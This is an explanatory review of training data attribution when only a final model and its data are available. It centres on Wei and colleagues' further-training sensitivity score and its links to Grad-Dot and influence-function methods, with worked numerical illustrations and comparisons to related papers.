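# Attributing a model's behavior to its training data when only the final model is available: the work of Dennis Wei and colleagues

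## What attribution can mean without the training history

Training data attribution is the study of how a machine learning model's behavior depends on its training examples. An attribution method scores each training example by its importance to one of the model's outputs, such as a prediction. People use these scores to find mislabelled data, choose data for later training, trace a model's statement to a source, and argue over which data owners deserve payment.

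Many attribution methods assume that the person using them trained the model or could retrain it. But a user might download a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and whose labelled training sentences are public. If the classifier labels a plainly hostile sentence positive, the user may want to know which training sentences led to the mistake. The user has the model's weights and the training sentences, but no training script, record of the settings or saved intermediate states.

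The file of numbers holds the model's parameters, written θ, which determine the output the model gives for each input. Training adjusts them using a loss L(z; θ), a number that is large when the model does badly on example z and near zero when it does well. The gradient of the loss lists its rate of change with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. A training algorithm computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats this many times, usually taking the examples in random order. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through training.

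The thing to attribute is the value of an output function g(z, θ), which turns the model's behavior on a test example z into a single number. A common choice for g is the loss on z. Each training example zᵢ then receives an attribution score aᵢ. The simplest recipe for the score is leave-one-out retraining: train on the full dataset D, train again from scratch on D without zᵢ (written D₋ᵢ), and take the difference,

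aᵢ = g(z, θ(D₋ᵢ)) − g(z, θ(D)).

If g is the loss, a positive score means that the model does worse on z without zᵢ, so zᵢ was helpful. The user with the downloaded classifier cannot follow this procedure because they have no means of training a model.

### Three levels of access

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) study this user's position in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. Lead author Dennis Wei is a trustworthy AI researcher at IBM Research who works on interpretability, fairness and causal inference. The paper sorts attribution problems by what the attributor has access to.

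An attributor who has the training algorithm can retrain the model on the dataset minus one example, or on hundreds of random subsets. Two runs on the same data usually produce different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples differ. Scores from retraining, averaged over such runs, therefore explain the algorithm by showing how the models it tends to produce vary with the data.

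If checkpoints are available, the attributor can follow the original training run. At each checkpoint, the dot product of the loss gradients for zᵢ and the test example estimates how much a training step on zᵢ would have lowered the test example's loss. Adding up these estimates across checkpoints explains the trajectory, the path training took to produce one particular model.

In the final-model-only setting, the attributor has only the final parameters θᶠ and the training data. They can still compute any output, loss or gradient at θᶠ, and can continue training from θᶠ with a procedure they choose. Without the training history, attribution can explain only the final model.

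### From contribution to sensitivity

Retraining measures a training example's contribution, which is the difference between the model that the original training produced and the model it would have produced without that example. Measuring this difference requires the training algorithm, because the training has to be run again without the example. The final parameters θᶠ are not enough, since many training histories could have led to them and θᶠ doesn't show which one did. In their conference slides, Wei and colleagues say that one "can't go back in time with only the final model". One can, however, continue training the final model with and without an example zᵢ and compare the outputs. This comparison measures the model's sensitivity to zᵢ, which Wei and colleagues make the object of attribution in place of contribution.

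The premise about the final parameters is the most open to question, and it is worded tentatively in the paper itself, which says the setting "does not seem to permit" an estimate of contribution. For some models the premise is false. If the total loss is strictly convex, as it usually is in linear or logistic regression, it has a single minimum, and every run that converges ends there regardless of its history. For neural networks the history does affect the result, and there is some direct evidence that the training path holds information about contribution that the final model lacks. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, tracked the contributions of data while training GPT-2, a small language model. General text contributed a lot early on, whatever the later task, and then contributed less as text closer to the task contributed more. A method that uses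 only the finished model cannot recover that sequence.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run*, an earlier paper by the same authors, criticizes retraining even for people who have the training algorithm. Scores from retraining are identical for every model that a given algorithm produces, so they describe an average and cannot explain the one model that somebody has trained and deployed. The paper instead computes scores during the training run, which doesn't help someone who has only the final model. Its appendix acknowledges that retraining is still the right tool for understanding the learning process in general.

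Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) partly answer this complaint in *MAGIC*, which splits the error of any attribution method into two parts. One is the gap between the method's prediction and the algorithm's average output, which a better method can shrink. The other is the variance of the output from run to run, which no method can attribute to the data because the data did not cause it. If the initial parameters and the order of the examples are fixed, this variance drops to zero, and retraining shows how this particular model would have turned out on other data. With both fixed, they removed random one-percent subsets from an image classifier's training set and predicted the resulting losses. Their predictions correlated with the true losses at 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods.

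Contribution to one specific model is a sound quantity to measure, and people with full control of the training can estimate it well. The only argument for measuring sensitivity instead is lack of access to the training. A user who had the training script and the random seeds would have little reason to settle for sensitivity.

Wei and colleagues took some time to say explicitly that their paper changed the question. Wei wrote it with Inkit Padhi, Soumya Ghosh, Amit Dhurandhar, Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy and Maria Chang. They first presented it at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop called Attributing Model Behavior at Scale, posted a preprint in December 2024, and published the revised version in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. The workshop abstract already mentions sensitivity, but it presents further training only as a gold standard for attribution in the final-model-only setting. The 2025 abstract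 adds a sentence beginning "We reframe the problem", and in the acknowledgements Wei and colleagues thank the anonymous reviewers for making clear that the work does this. The change matters because a reader of the earlier description could mistake the scores for a low-compute estimate of contribution.

Once a model has fully learned a training example, leaving it out of further training can have almost no effect, even if leaving it out of the original training would have had a large one. Suppose a classifier learned the meaning of a rare word from a single training sentence. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the sentence's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. As p rises from 0.5 early in training to 0.999 once the model has learned the sentence, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.001, which by itself makes the gradient 500 times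 smaller. Further training then goes almost the same way with or without the sentence, so the measured sensitivity to it is close to zero. But a model retrained from scratch without the sentence might get the word wrong.

A reviewer raised this problem, noting that sensitivity may be hard to measure once a model has saturated on an example, and Wei and colleagues list it among the limitations of their setting. They describe sensitivity as "a localized notion of contribution". A score near zero could therefore mean either that the example never mattered or that the model has already learned all it can from it. This ambiguity may not matter much to someone deciding what to do next with a model, but it matters a great deal to a writer who wants a share of the revenue, because the writer's claim depends on the text's past effect on the model. The user with the misclassified sentence is somewhere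 in between, because they asked which sentences led to the mistake and are offered the sentences to which the model is still sensitive.

### Whether the data are there

The final-model-only setting assumes access to the training data but not to the training algorithm or checkpoints. For many downloadable models, that assumption is optimistic. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. Models whose makers had disclosed their training data and made them available accounted for 79.3 percent of downloads in the period up to 2022, but under 40 percent in 2025. The share for models with no disclosure at all rose from 9.8 to 43.1 percent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training data among the subjects on which developers are most opaque. DeepSeek and Alibaba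 publish their models' weights but still score 32 and 26 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the online edition of the same survey.

Partial disclosure does not help much either. The European Open Source AI Index counts the release of any one of four things as disclosure: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. An attributor who has to score individual examples needs the full dataset. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) observes that open weights are enough for evaluating and comparing models, but that answering questions about the role of training data often also requires the data, checkpoints or gradients.

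One might try to reconstruct the missing training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) start from a base model and its fine-tuned descendant, and search public text for documents whose combined gradient points along the difference between the two sets of parameters. On a news classification task, a model trained on the documents they found reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 65 percent for randomly chosen documents and 88 percent for the real data. However, the recovered documents are substitutes with a similar effect on training, so an attribution score for one of them gives no information about any example the developer used.

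The premise holds best for small models and for fine-tuning. The film-review classifier may well have been fine-tuned from a language model whose original training text is unavailable, but its user can still attribute predictions to the labelled sentences used in fine-tuning.

### Having the data but not the model

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, also assume that the attributor has the data. They argue that without candidate examples the task turns into a different one, guessing whether a given text was in the training set at all, and that laws such as the EU's AI Act are pushing developers toward disclosure. (The Act asks for summaries of the data, which is a good deal less than the data.) What they take away is the model. Beside a baseline of full access they define five restricted scenarios:

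- The attributor knows the type of architecture and can query the model.
- The attributor knows the architecture but cannot query the model.
- The attributor can query the model but does not know its architecture.
- The attributor has neither.
- The attributor knows the full configuration but has no trained model and wants to avoid the cost of training one.

Wei's user has the model but cannot reproduce it. Zhang's attributor is in nearly the opposite position, so they train a proxy (a substitute model) on the same data and compute attribution scores on the proxy.

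Zhang and colleagues evaluate the attribution scores with the linear datamodeling score. They draw 50 random subsets of the training data, retrain the target model on each, and record its output on a test example. They then predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across all the subsets. It is 1 when the predicted order matches the actual order perfectly and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

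Their image experiment had a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, as its target, trained on 5,000 pictures of cats and dogs. With proxies trained from scratch, the results were these:

| Proxy | Parameters relative to target | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, identical | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9, wider | 1.57 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9, smaller | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9, deeper | 2.28 | 0.28 |
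| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.05 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution through a proxy works only when its architecture is similar to the target's, and that size is secondary. The table mostly supports this, but ResNet-18 does badly even though it belongs to the same broad family as the target, so knowing the family may not be enough. Size also mattered when the target was a six-layer music model. A three-layer proxy did about as well as an identical one (0.45 against 0.46), but a nine-layer proxy scored only 0.29. Training the proxy to imitate the target's outputs, which query access makes possible, hardly changed the results; two models can give the same answers and still have quite different gradients.

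The most telling result for Wei's user comes from GPT-2, which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on a set of Wikipedia articles. They computed attribution scores twice, on the fine-tuned model and on the original GPT-2. The scores from the original did slightly better, at 0.18 against 0.16, even though it had never trained on that set. Its scores therefore cannot reflect how those articles changed the fine-tuned model's parameters.

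Part of the explanation is how attributions are evaluated. The linear datamodeling score compares them with the outputs of freshly retrained models, so it measures how well they describe a configuration and a training algorithm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot show whether attributions are right for a specific checkpoint, and they suggest developing evaluation measures for individual trained models.

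## Further training as the measure of sensitivity

Wei and colleagues propose measuring sensitivity with a score in which every training run starts from the given model. They call this score a gold standard for the final-model-only setting, meaning a reference for judging methods that need less computation, even when the score itself takes too much computation for everyday use.

To score a training example zᵢ, one proceeds as follows:

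1. Start at the final parameters θᶠ and train for a while on the full dataset D. This moves the parameters by some amount Δθ(D).
2. Return to θᶠ and train in the same way on D₋ᵢ, the dataset minus zᵢ. This moves the parameters by Δθ(D₋ᵢ).
3. Compute the output g on the test example z for both models, and subtract the full-data output from the other one.
4. Repeat with the training data in many different random orders, and average the differences.

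The result is the further-training score,

aᵢ* = E[ g(z, θᶠ + Δθ(D₋ᵢ, ξ)) − g(z, θᶠ + Δθ(D, ξ)) ],

where ξ is the random order of the data and E is the average over orders. Training here means lowering the total loss R(D′; θ), the sum of L(zⱼ; θ) over whichever dataset D′ is in use. The change Δθ(D′) approximately minimizes R(D′; θᶠ + Δθ), starting from Δθ = 0. It is only approximate because a neural network's loss can have many minima, and a short run need not reach any of them.

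As in leave-one-out retraining, if g is the test loss, a positive score means the training example is helpful, and a negative score means it is harmful.

The attributor has to choose the training procedure. In their main experiments, Wei and colleagues reuse the original optimizer at a tenth of its learning rate, reasoning that θᶠ is already closer to convergence than a fresh model. Someone with only the downloaded model may have to guess the optimizer, so two careful people could get different scores.

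### Correcting for extra training and for random order

To save computation or avoid overfitting, developers usually stop training before reaching a stationary point, where the gradient of the total training loss is zero. Further training then changes the model with or without zᵢ, and this change can be much larger than the effect of a single example. If θᶠ were a stationary point, further training on D would not move the parameters, and one could compare the leave-one-out run with θᶠ itself, without the full-data run.

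As an illustration with invented numbers, take a model with one parameter θ, which is also its prediction. It has 100 training targets with a mean of 2, and one of them equals 5. Each loss is half the squared error. The final parameter is 1.5, so training stopped short of the minimum at 2. The test target is 3. One gradient step of size 0.001 on the summed loss gives these results:

| Model | θ | Test loss |
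|---|---|---|
| As given | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| After a step on all 100 examples | 1.55 | 1.05125 |
| After a step without the target of 5 | 1.5465 | 1.05633 |

The target of 5 pulls θ upward, toward the test target, so it should count as helpful. The adjusted score is positive, as expected, at 1.05633 − 1.05125, or about +0.0051. Comparing the leave-one-out run with the starting loss instead gives 1.05633 − 1.125, or about −0.0687, which has the wrong sign. The other 99 examples improved the model so much that they hide the effect of leaving out one helpful example. By that comparison, even an example with a target of 50 would look harmful.

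For a given test example, this correction subtracts the same number from every training example's result, which moves the zero point without changing the ranking. The correction is therefore needed to tell whether a training example helps or harms, but not to list the ten most helpful ones.

Because the examples are in random order, two runs from θᶠ on the same data end at different parameters, and reshuffling the data may change the output more than removing one example does. Wei and colleagues treat the order as a nuisance and average over 100 random orders. Every run starts at θᶠ, so the average still describes the given model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, likewise fault traditional attribution methods for not properly accounting for training randomness.

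Removing an example adds randomness, because zᵢ falls in a different batch each time. Wei and colleagues avoid this by keeping zᵢ in the data and subtracting L(zᵢ; θ)/n from the loss of every batch, where n is the number of training examples. An epoch (one pass through the data) has about n/B batches of size B, so the subtracted terms have a total weight of about 1/B. This roughly cancels the weight of 1/B that zᵢ has in its own batch.

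On two of their datasets, subtracting the full-data output still left all the scores shifted by a common amount that varied from epoch to epoch. For their main results, they instead subtract the average output of all the leave-one-out runs. This makes the scores for each test example sum to zero across the training examples tested. A positive score then means that a training example is more helpful than the average one tested, but it may not help.

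### Where further training matches retraining

A strictly convex loss has a single minimum, so training on D₋ᵢ to convergence gives the same parameters whether it starts from θᶠ or from scratch. If θᶠ is already the minimum for D, the full-data run leaves the parameters unchanged, and the further-training score reduces to the leave-one-out retraining score. The random order of the data also has little effect on the result.

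The one-parameter model above is such a case. Trained to convergence, its parameter reaches 2 with all the data and about 1.9697 without the target of 5. The test losses are 0.5 and 0.5308, so the score is +0.0308, and retraining from any starting value would give the same score. The two procedures are equivalent only if they minimize the same total loss. If the developer added a penalty on large weights and the attributor leaves it out, further training will move toward a different minimum.

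This guarantee does not hold for neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that a network with more parameters than training examples has many minima, and that the one it reaches depends heavily on how training proceeds. A run that starts at θᶠ tends to settle near θᶠ, while a run from scratch may end far away. Further training is then no longer a way to retrain with less compute, and its result needs a separate justification.

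Earlier researchers used further training as a way to retrain with less computation. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained a small network on Iris, a classic dataset of flower measurements, for 60,000 steps. To find the true effect of removing an example, they trained for another 7,500 steps from the resulting parameters. They used the whole dataset at every step, so there was no random order to average over. They also did not correct for incomplete convergence.

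Bae and colleagues made that correction. In their "two-stage" procedure, they train the model further on the full data and, separately, on the data minus one example, then add the difference between the two resulting sets of parameters to the original ones. They compared the resulting changes in test loss with the predictions of influence functions, which use gradients and curvature to estimate the effect of removing an example. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, the correlation was 0.92 with the correction and 0.44 without it. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, it was 0.69 with the correction and 0.05 without it. The correction can change the correlation because Bae and colleagues subtract parameters. Wei and colleagues subtract outputs, which shifts all the results by a constant and so leaves the correlation unchanged.

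Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, also measured influence by further training, and Wei and colleagues took the technique of subtracting a small loss term from every batch from that paper. Their main addition to the procedure is averaging over random orders, which they say "appears to be new". Basu and colleagues used further training to save computation, whereas Wei and colleagues use it to define the quantity that an attribution method should estimate.

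### What the scores pick out

To check whether their definition picks out anything of interest, Wei and colleagues tested whether their scores could find mislabelled data. They used three classification datasets: FICO, which concerns credit risk; Folktables, survey records from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000; and SST-2, sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The SST-2 model was BERT, a pretrained language model that they had fine-tuned for the task. In each dataset, they flipped the labels of a random 20 percent of the training examples they were going to score, then did one epoch of further training.

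They measured the result by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Over 40 trials, the average AUC was 0.758 for FICO, 0.627 for Folktables and 0.995 for SST-2. The SST-2 trials took about 400 GPU-hours in total, which at 12 minutes a run is enough for only one run per example in each trial. The near-perfect separation on SST-2 therefore seems not to have depended on averaging over repeated runs.

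This is decent evidence that the scores measure something real, although the Folktables result is weak. It is less clear that finding bad labels requires further training. Wei and colleagues do not say whether the original model was trained on the flipped labels. If it was trained on the correct ones, the flipped examples would have had a high loss before any further training, and sorting by loss might have found them with very little computation. They report no comparison with this simpler test.

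They also looked at individual cases, including a Folktables test example of a 61-year-old white man with a high income who worked as a sailor or ship's engineer. The most helpful training example they found was a 38-year-old construction laborer, also a white man with a high income. The most harmful was an 84-year-old white metalworker with a low income. As one would hope, both resemble the test example, and the harmful one has the opposite label.

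For the film reviews, the same two training sentences came out as most influential for almost every test sentence: "outnumber the hits by three-to-one", labelled negative, and "a fresh infusion", labelled positive. Wei and colleagues infer that, of the 50 training sentences tested, these were the most important for BERT to learn to classify sentiment in general. That is a claim about contribution, but the scores measure sensitivity. Another explanation is that BERT had not finished learning these two. Wei and colleagues note that the first is hard to classify because "hits" is normally a positive word, and a sentence that still has a large loss will tend to move the parameters more in further training. Either way, a user who wants to know why their classifier got one hostile sentence wrong would learn little from two sentences that come up for nearly every test sentence.

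Someone with only the final model might still be able to fix its mistakes. Schioppa and colleagues corrected wrong predictions in language and image models by taking a few training steps on influential examples. A measure of how further training on an example would change the final model suits this purpose, regardless of what the example did in the original training.

### How much further training

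Wei and colleagues leave open how long the further training should last. The effect of one example may be too small to measure after too little training, but after too much, the result describes models the given model could turn into rather than the given model itself.

The amount of further training can even reverse the sign of a score. Suppose another of the 100 examples in the illustration has a target of 1.8. After one step its score is about +0.0004, so it is helpful, because it pulls the parameter up from 1.5 toward the test target of 3. At convergence its score is about −0.0020, so it is harmful, because by then it is holding the parameter down.

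There is no settled convention for how long further training should last. Basu and colleagues trained for an eighth as many steps as in the original run, and Bae and colleagues for half as many epochs. Wei and colleagues trained for up to half the length of the original run on their two smallest datasets, up to a fifth on FICO and up to a quarter on Folktables. On SST-2, where the original run lasted 19 epochs, they stopped after one.

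Schioppa and colleagues give a reason to keep the runs short. Two runs whose losses differ slightly can drift apart, and with a constant learning rate they found that the gap grew faster than linearly with the number of steps. Predictions of influence therefore become less accurate as training continues, even if training is deterministic. Wei and colleagues suggest that the range over which simple approximations to further training remain accurate may partly determine how long to train. This is reasonable if the aim is to stay close to θᶠ, but if the approximations help determine the length of the gold-standard runs, those runs no longer test the approximations independently.

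### Groups and new data

The effect of removing several examples together can differ from the sum of their individual scores. Suppose a training set contains the same unusual sentence twice. Training further without one copy may change little because the other remains, while training without both could make the model forget what it learned from the sentence. Each copy then scores near zero, although removing both has a sizeable effect. The parameter changes do add up after a single gradient step, because the total gradient is a sum over examples. With more steps, removing one example also changes the gradients of the others.

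In a small image classifier, Bae and colleagues found that the gap between training from the given parameters and training from scratch grew as they removed a larger share of the data. Wei and colleagues score only single examples, because that is what the gradient-based methods they study estimate, and they leave groups of examples for later work.

They also note that one could train θᶠ further on examples that were not in its training data and measure what changes. Attribution would then become a way to predict which new data are worth training on, a problem known as data selection.

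Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn against assuming that data that mattered earlier in training will be useful later. Data that helped form an ability may have little left to add once the model has learned from it, and other data may become useful only after the model has learned something else. They conclude that developers should not simply give the most influential past examples the most weight in later training. The future usefulness they want to measure depends on the current checkpoint, the data mixture and the remaining training budget.

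Further training comes closer to that quantity than retraining does, because it starts from the current checkpoint. A sentence that the model has fully learned gets a score near zero, which is misleading about its past influence but may be a good guide to the value of more training on it. Still, Matlin and colleagues stress that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a whole mixture are separate questions, and that an estimate for one does not answer another. A leave-one-out score shows the effect of removing an old example, so a developer deciding whether to add a thousand new documents like it would have to test that directly.

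They recount a study by Coalson and colleagues, who traced the toxic output of a small language model to its training documents. The study shows that attribution scores can be a poor guide to the effect of removing documents. Dropping the highest-scoring 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by 10 percent at most. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at modeling ordinary text.

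### The cost

Matlin and colleagues, who report no new experiments, ask that any selection rule based on attribution beat less compute-intensive rules when both use the same total compute, including the compute for the attributions. Further training would have trouble meeting that standard. For BERT, one run took about 12 minutes on one GPU, including evaluations along the way. Scoring 50 training sentences with 100 random orders each required 5,000 runs, or about 1,000 GPU-hours. The same runs serve for any number of test sentences, so the compute needed depends almost entirely on the number of training examples.

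Wei and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the computation. The first is to use 10 or 20 orders, which in their experiments gave most of the benefit of 100. The second is to replace full training with a method such as LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Because LoRA restricts how the model can change, it might miss some of the sensitivity that full further training would reveal. Using fewer orders would not by itself make the method practical for a whole dataset. SST-2 has about 67,000 training sentences, and at 12 minutes a run, scoring all of them with 10 orders each would take about 134,000 GPU-hours.

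## How gradient-based methods approximate further training

Gradient-based attribution methods avoid repeated training runs by estimating the result of further training from derivatives of the loss and the output at the final parameters. Wei and colleagues show that several existing methods can be derived from one such estimate, although earlier researchers had mostly presented those methods as substitutes for retraining.

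### A simpler loss near the final model

The derivation assumes that further training changes the parameters only a little. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value, slope and curvature at one point, can then replace the total loss. The slope is the gradient ∇R. The curvature is the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Further training on a dataset D′ then approximately amounts to finding the parameter change δ that minimizes

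R(D′) + ∇R(D′)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH(D′)δ + (λ/2)‖δ‖²,

with the loss and its derivatives all evaluated at θᶠ. Here aᵀb is the dot product of a and b, and δ(D′) will stand for the solution.

The last term, called damping, penalizes large changes and so keeps δ in the region where the expansion is accurate. It also ensures a minimum exists. A neural network's loss can curve downward in some directions, and without damping the approximate loss would decrease without bound along them. The damping strength λ therefore has to exceed the steepest downward curvature.

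A first-order expansion of the output g gives the estimated score:

âᵢ = ∇g(z)ᵀ(δ(D₋ᵢ) − δ(D)).

The score is large and positive if leaving out zᵢ moves the parameters in a direction that raises g.

### First order: comparing gradients

The simplest version leaves out the curvature term. The solution for the full dataset is then δ(D) = −∇R(D)/λ, which is one step of gradient descent with step size 1/λ. Without zᵢ, the solution is −(∇R(D) − ∇L(zᵢ))/λ. The gradient of the full dataset cancels when one subtracts, leaving

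âᵢ = (1/λ) ∇g(z)ᵀ∇L(zᵢ).

This is Grad-Dot, the dot product of the test gradient and the training gradient. The factor 1/λ is the same for every training example, so it does not affect the ranking.

In the illustration with 100 targets, where the final parameter is 1.5, the gradient is −1.5 for the test loss and −3.5 for the target of 5. With 1/λ equal to the step size of 0.001, Grad-Dot predicts a score of 0.00525, while the measured score for the single step is 0.0051. The small error comes from treating the test loss as a straight line.

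TracIn sums these gradient dot products across the checkpoints of the original run, so Grad-Dot is TracIn with only the final checkpoint. The derivation does not cover the full sum.

It also doesn't justify Grad-Cos, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. An example with a longer gradient changes the parameters more in further training, and Grad-Cos removes that difference. With a single parameter the cosine can only be 1 or −1, so the targets of 5 and 1.8 in the illustration both get a score of 1, although the first has a gradient almost twelve times as large. Grad-Cos may still be useful when the aim is to keep a few examples with large losses from topping every list, rather than to predict further training.

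### Second order: influence functions

Keeping the curvature term leads to influence functions. Suppose one subtracts ε L(zᵢ) from the total loss, where ε = 0 leaves the example in place and ε = 1 removes it. At the minimum of the approximate loss, the gradient is zero:

∇R − ε∇L(zᵢ) + (H − εHᵢ + λI)δ = 0.

Here Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on zᵢ alone, and I is the identity matrix. With ε = 0 the solution is δ(D) = −(H + λI)⁻¹∇R, the estimated change from further training on all the data. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε shows how fast the solution moves as the example loses weight. The result is Proposition 1 of Wei and colleagues:

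δ(D₋ᵢ,ε) − δ(D) ≈ ε (H + λI)⁻¹ (∇L(zᵢ) + Hᵢδ(D)),

where D₋ᵢ,ε is the dataset with the reduced weight on zᵢ. Setting ε to 1 gives the estimate for leaving the example out.

The extra term Hᵢδ(D) matters when training stopped before a stationary point. Further training on the full data then moves the model, which changes the loss gradient at zᵢ. The sum in the last bracket approximates that gradient after the move. At a stationary point, δ(D) is zero and the formula reduces to the standard one, ε(H + λI)⁻¹∇L(zᵢ).

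Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning. Their main derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and a model that minimizes it. For a model that has not converged, they consider a Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss. They split this step into a part that is the same for every example and a part that depends on zᵢ, and ignore products of ε with the remaining gradient. The extra term in Proposition 1 is one of these products.

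The illustration shows what this omission can cost. The table gives the change in the parameter from removing one example, with training to convergence and no damping:

| Calculation | Target of 5 | Target of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual further training | −0.0303 | +0.0020 |
| Standard formula | −0.035 | −0.003 |
| Proposition 1 | −0.030 | +0.002 |

The standard formula gives the wrong sign for the target of 1.8, because it doesn't account for how the target's pull reverses as the parameter moves from 1.5 to 2. Koh and Liang's omission of the extra term is reasonable if that term is small compared with the example's own gradient. But an example that the model already fits well has a small gradient, so the extra term may not be small by comparison. The omission doesn't change the ranking in this illustration, because it shifts every prediction by the same amount, but it could in a neural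 network, where examples have different Hessians.

Even Proposition 1 leaves some error. Its parameter change for the target of 5 gives a predicted score of 0.045, while the actual score at convergence is 0.0308. The prediction uses the slope of the test loss at a parameter value of 1.5, but the slope is a third smaller at 2.

Wei and colleagues also leave out the extra term in their experiments, to match existing methods. They suggest the general formula as a starting point for better methods. A practical version would estimate δ(D), shift the model's parameters by that amount, and compute the gradient of zᵢ there, which avoids computing Hᵢ.

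### Making the curvature manageable

A model with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, which is too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, so they use these products to solve (H + λI)s = ∇g(z) approximately for s. Each training example's score is then the dot product of s with that example's gradient, so the equation has to be solved only once per test example.

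Many methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton approximation. Write the loss on an example as ℓ(f), where f is the model's output and ℓ is a convex function such as squared error. By the chain rule, the Hessian of that loss is

ℓ″(f) ∇f∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f.

The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps only the first part. This part never curves downward, so adding any positive damping makes the matrix invertible. Computing this part requires only first derivatives of the model. The discarded part is small when the model fits the example well or when its output is nearly linear in the parameters.

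Existing methods differ mainly in how they handle the inverse. Some use eigenvectors of the curvature matrix, which are directions that can be treated independently. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction.

| Method | How it handles the inverse | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | Improves a trial solution for s step by step, using all the data each time | Stops before the exact solution |
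| LiSSA | Builds s as a long sum, using a random batch for each new term | Cuts the sum short and adds noise from the batches |
| Arnoldi | Keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and divides by those eigenvalues | Ignores every other direction |
| TRAK with one model | Projects the gradients at random onto far fewer dimensions and inverts a small matrix | Loses detail in the projection, has no damping and sets ℓ″ to 1 |
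| EK-FAC | Treats each layer separately and builds its matrix from two much smaller ones (a Kronecker product) | Ignores interactions between layers and simplifies those within them |
| DataInf | Inverts a separate matrix for each example and averages the inverses | Treats the average of inverses as the inverse of the average, and ignores interactions between layers |

Conjugate gradient and LiSSA can use either the true Hessian or the Gauss-Newton matrix. Arnoldi uses the true Hessian, and the other three start from Gauss-Newton or a variant of it. The full version of TRAK averages over many separately trained models, which someone with only the final model cannot do.

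Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, analyze the errors of LiSSA and EK-FAC. The error from cutting LiSSA's sum short shrinks with each added term, but an accurate result can take thousands of terms. More computation cannot reduce EK-FAC's error, but they conclude that for large models this error is much smaller than LiSSA's truncation error. But their argument assumes that EK-FAC finds the right eigenvectors and gets only the eigenvalues wrong. This leaves out the error from ignoring interactions between layers, so their conclusion is too strong.

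DataInf averages the inverses of many matrices instead of inverting their average. Each matrix is built from a single example's gradient, so it has curvature in only one direction, and with damping its inverse is 1/λ in every other direction. The average of these inverses therefore stays close to 1/λ in most directions, and Grad-Dot amounts to multiplying by 1/λ. Wei and colleagues write DataInf as a version of Grad-Dot with a separate weight for each layer, minus a correction that seems to be small in their experiments.

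### Short runs and long runs

Grad-Dot and influence functions can rank the same examples very differently. As a second illustration, again with invented numbers, take a model with two parameters whose total loss has curvature 100 along one and 1 along the other. Each of two training examples has a constant gradient of size 1, one example along each parameter. The test gradient is also 1 along both. With gradient steps of size 0.001, leaving out an example shifts its parameter as follows:

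| Steps of further training | Example along curvature 100 | Example along curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.63 |
| Convergence | 0.010 | 1.0 |

The two examples have equal effects after one step, as Grad-Dot predicts. At convergence the ratio of their effects is 1 to 100, as influence functions without damping predict. The rest of the data soon stops the shift along the steep parameter from growing, but it only weakly resists the shift along the shallow one, which keeps growing for thousands of steps.

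Damping adds a constant λ to the curvature, which changes which row of the table an influence function approximates. With λ = 10, dividing each gradient by its curvature plus λ gives shifts of 0.009 and 0.091, close to the actual shifts after 100 steps. A very large λ makes the differences in curvature negligible and gives the same ranking as Grad-Dot. As Bae and colleagues note, earlier research on quadratic losses found that stopping early acts much like a penalty on the size of the change. Although λ is also used to make a matrix invertible, choosing its value is thus partly a choice of how much further training to imitate.

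LiSSA's sum has the same form as a series of gradient steps on the quadratic loss, so cutting it short resembles ending further training early. Arnoldi keeps the steepest directions and discards the shallow ones, where long training can have its largest effects. In the illustration, keeping only the steepest direction would give the second example a score of zero, although it matters 100 times as much at convergence.

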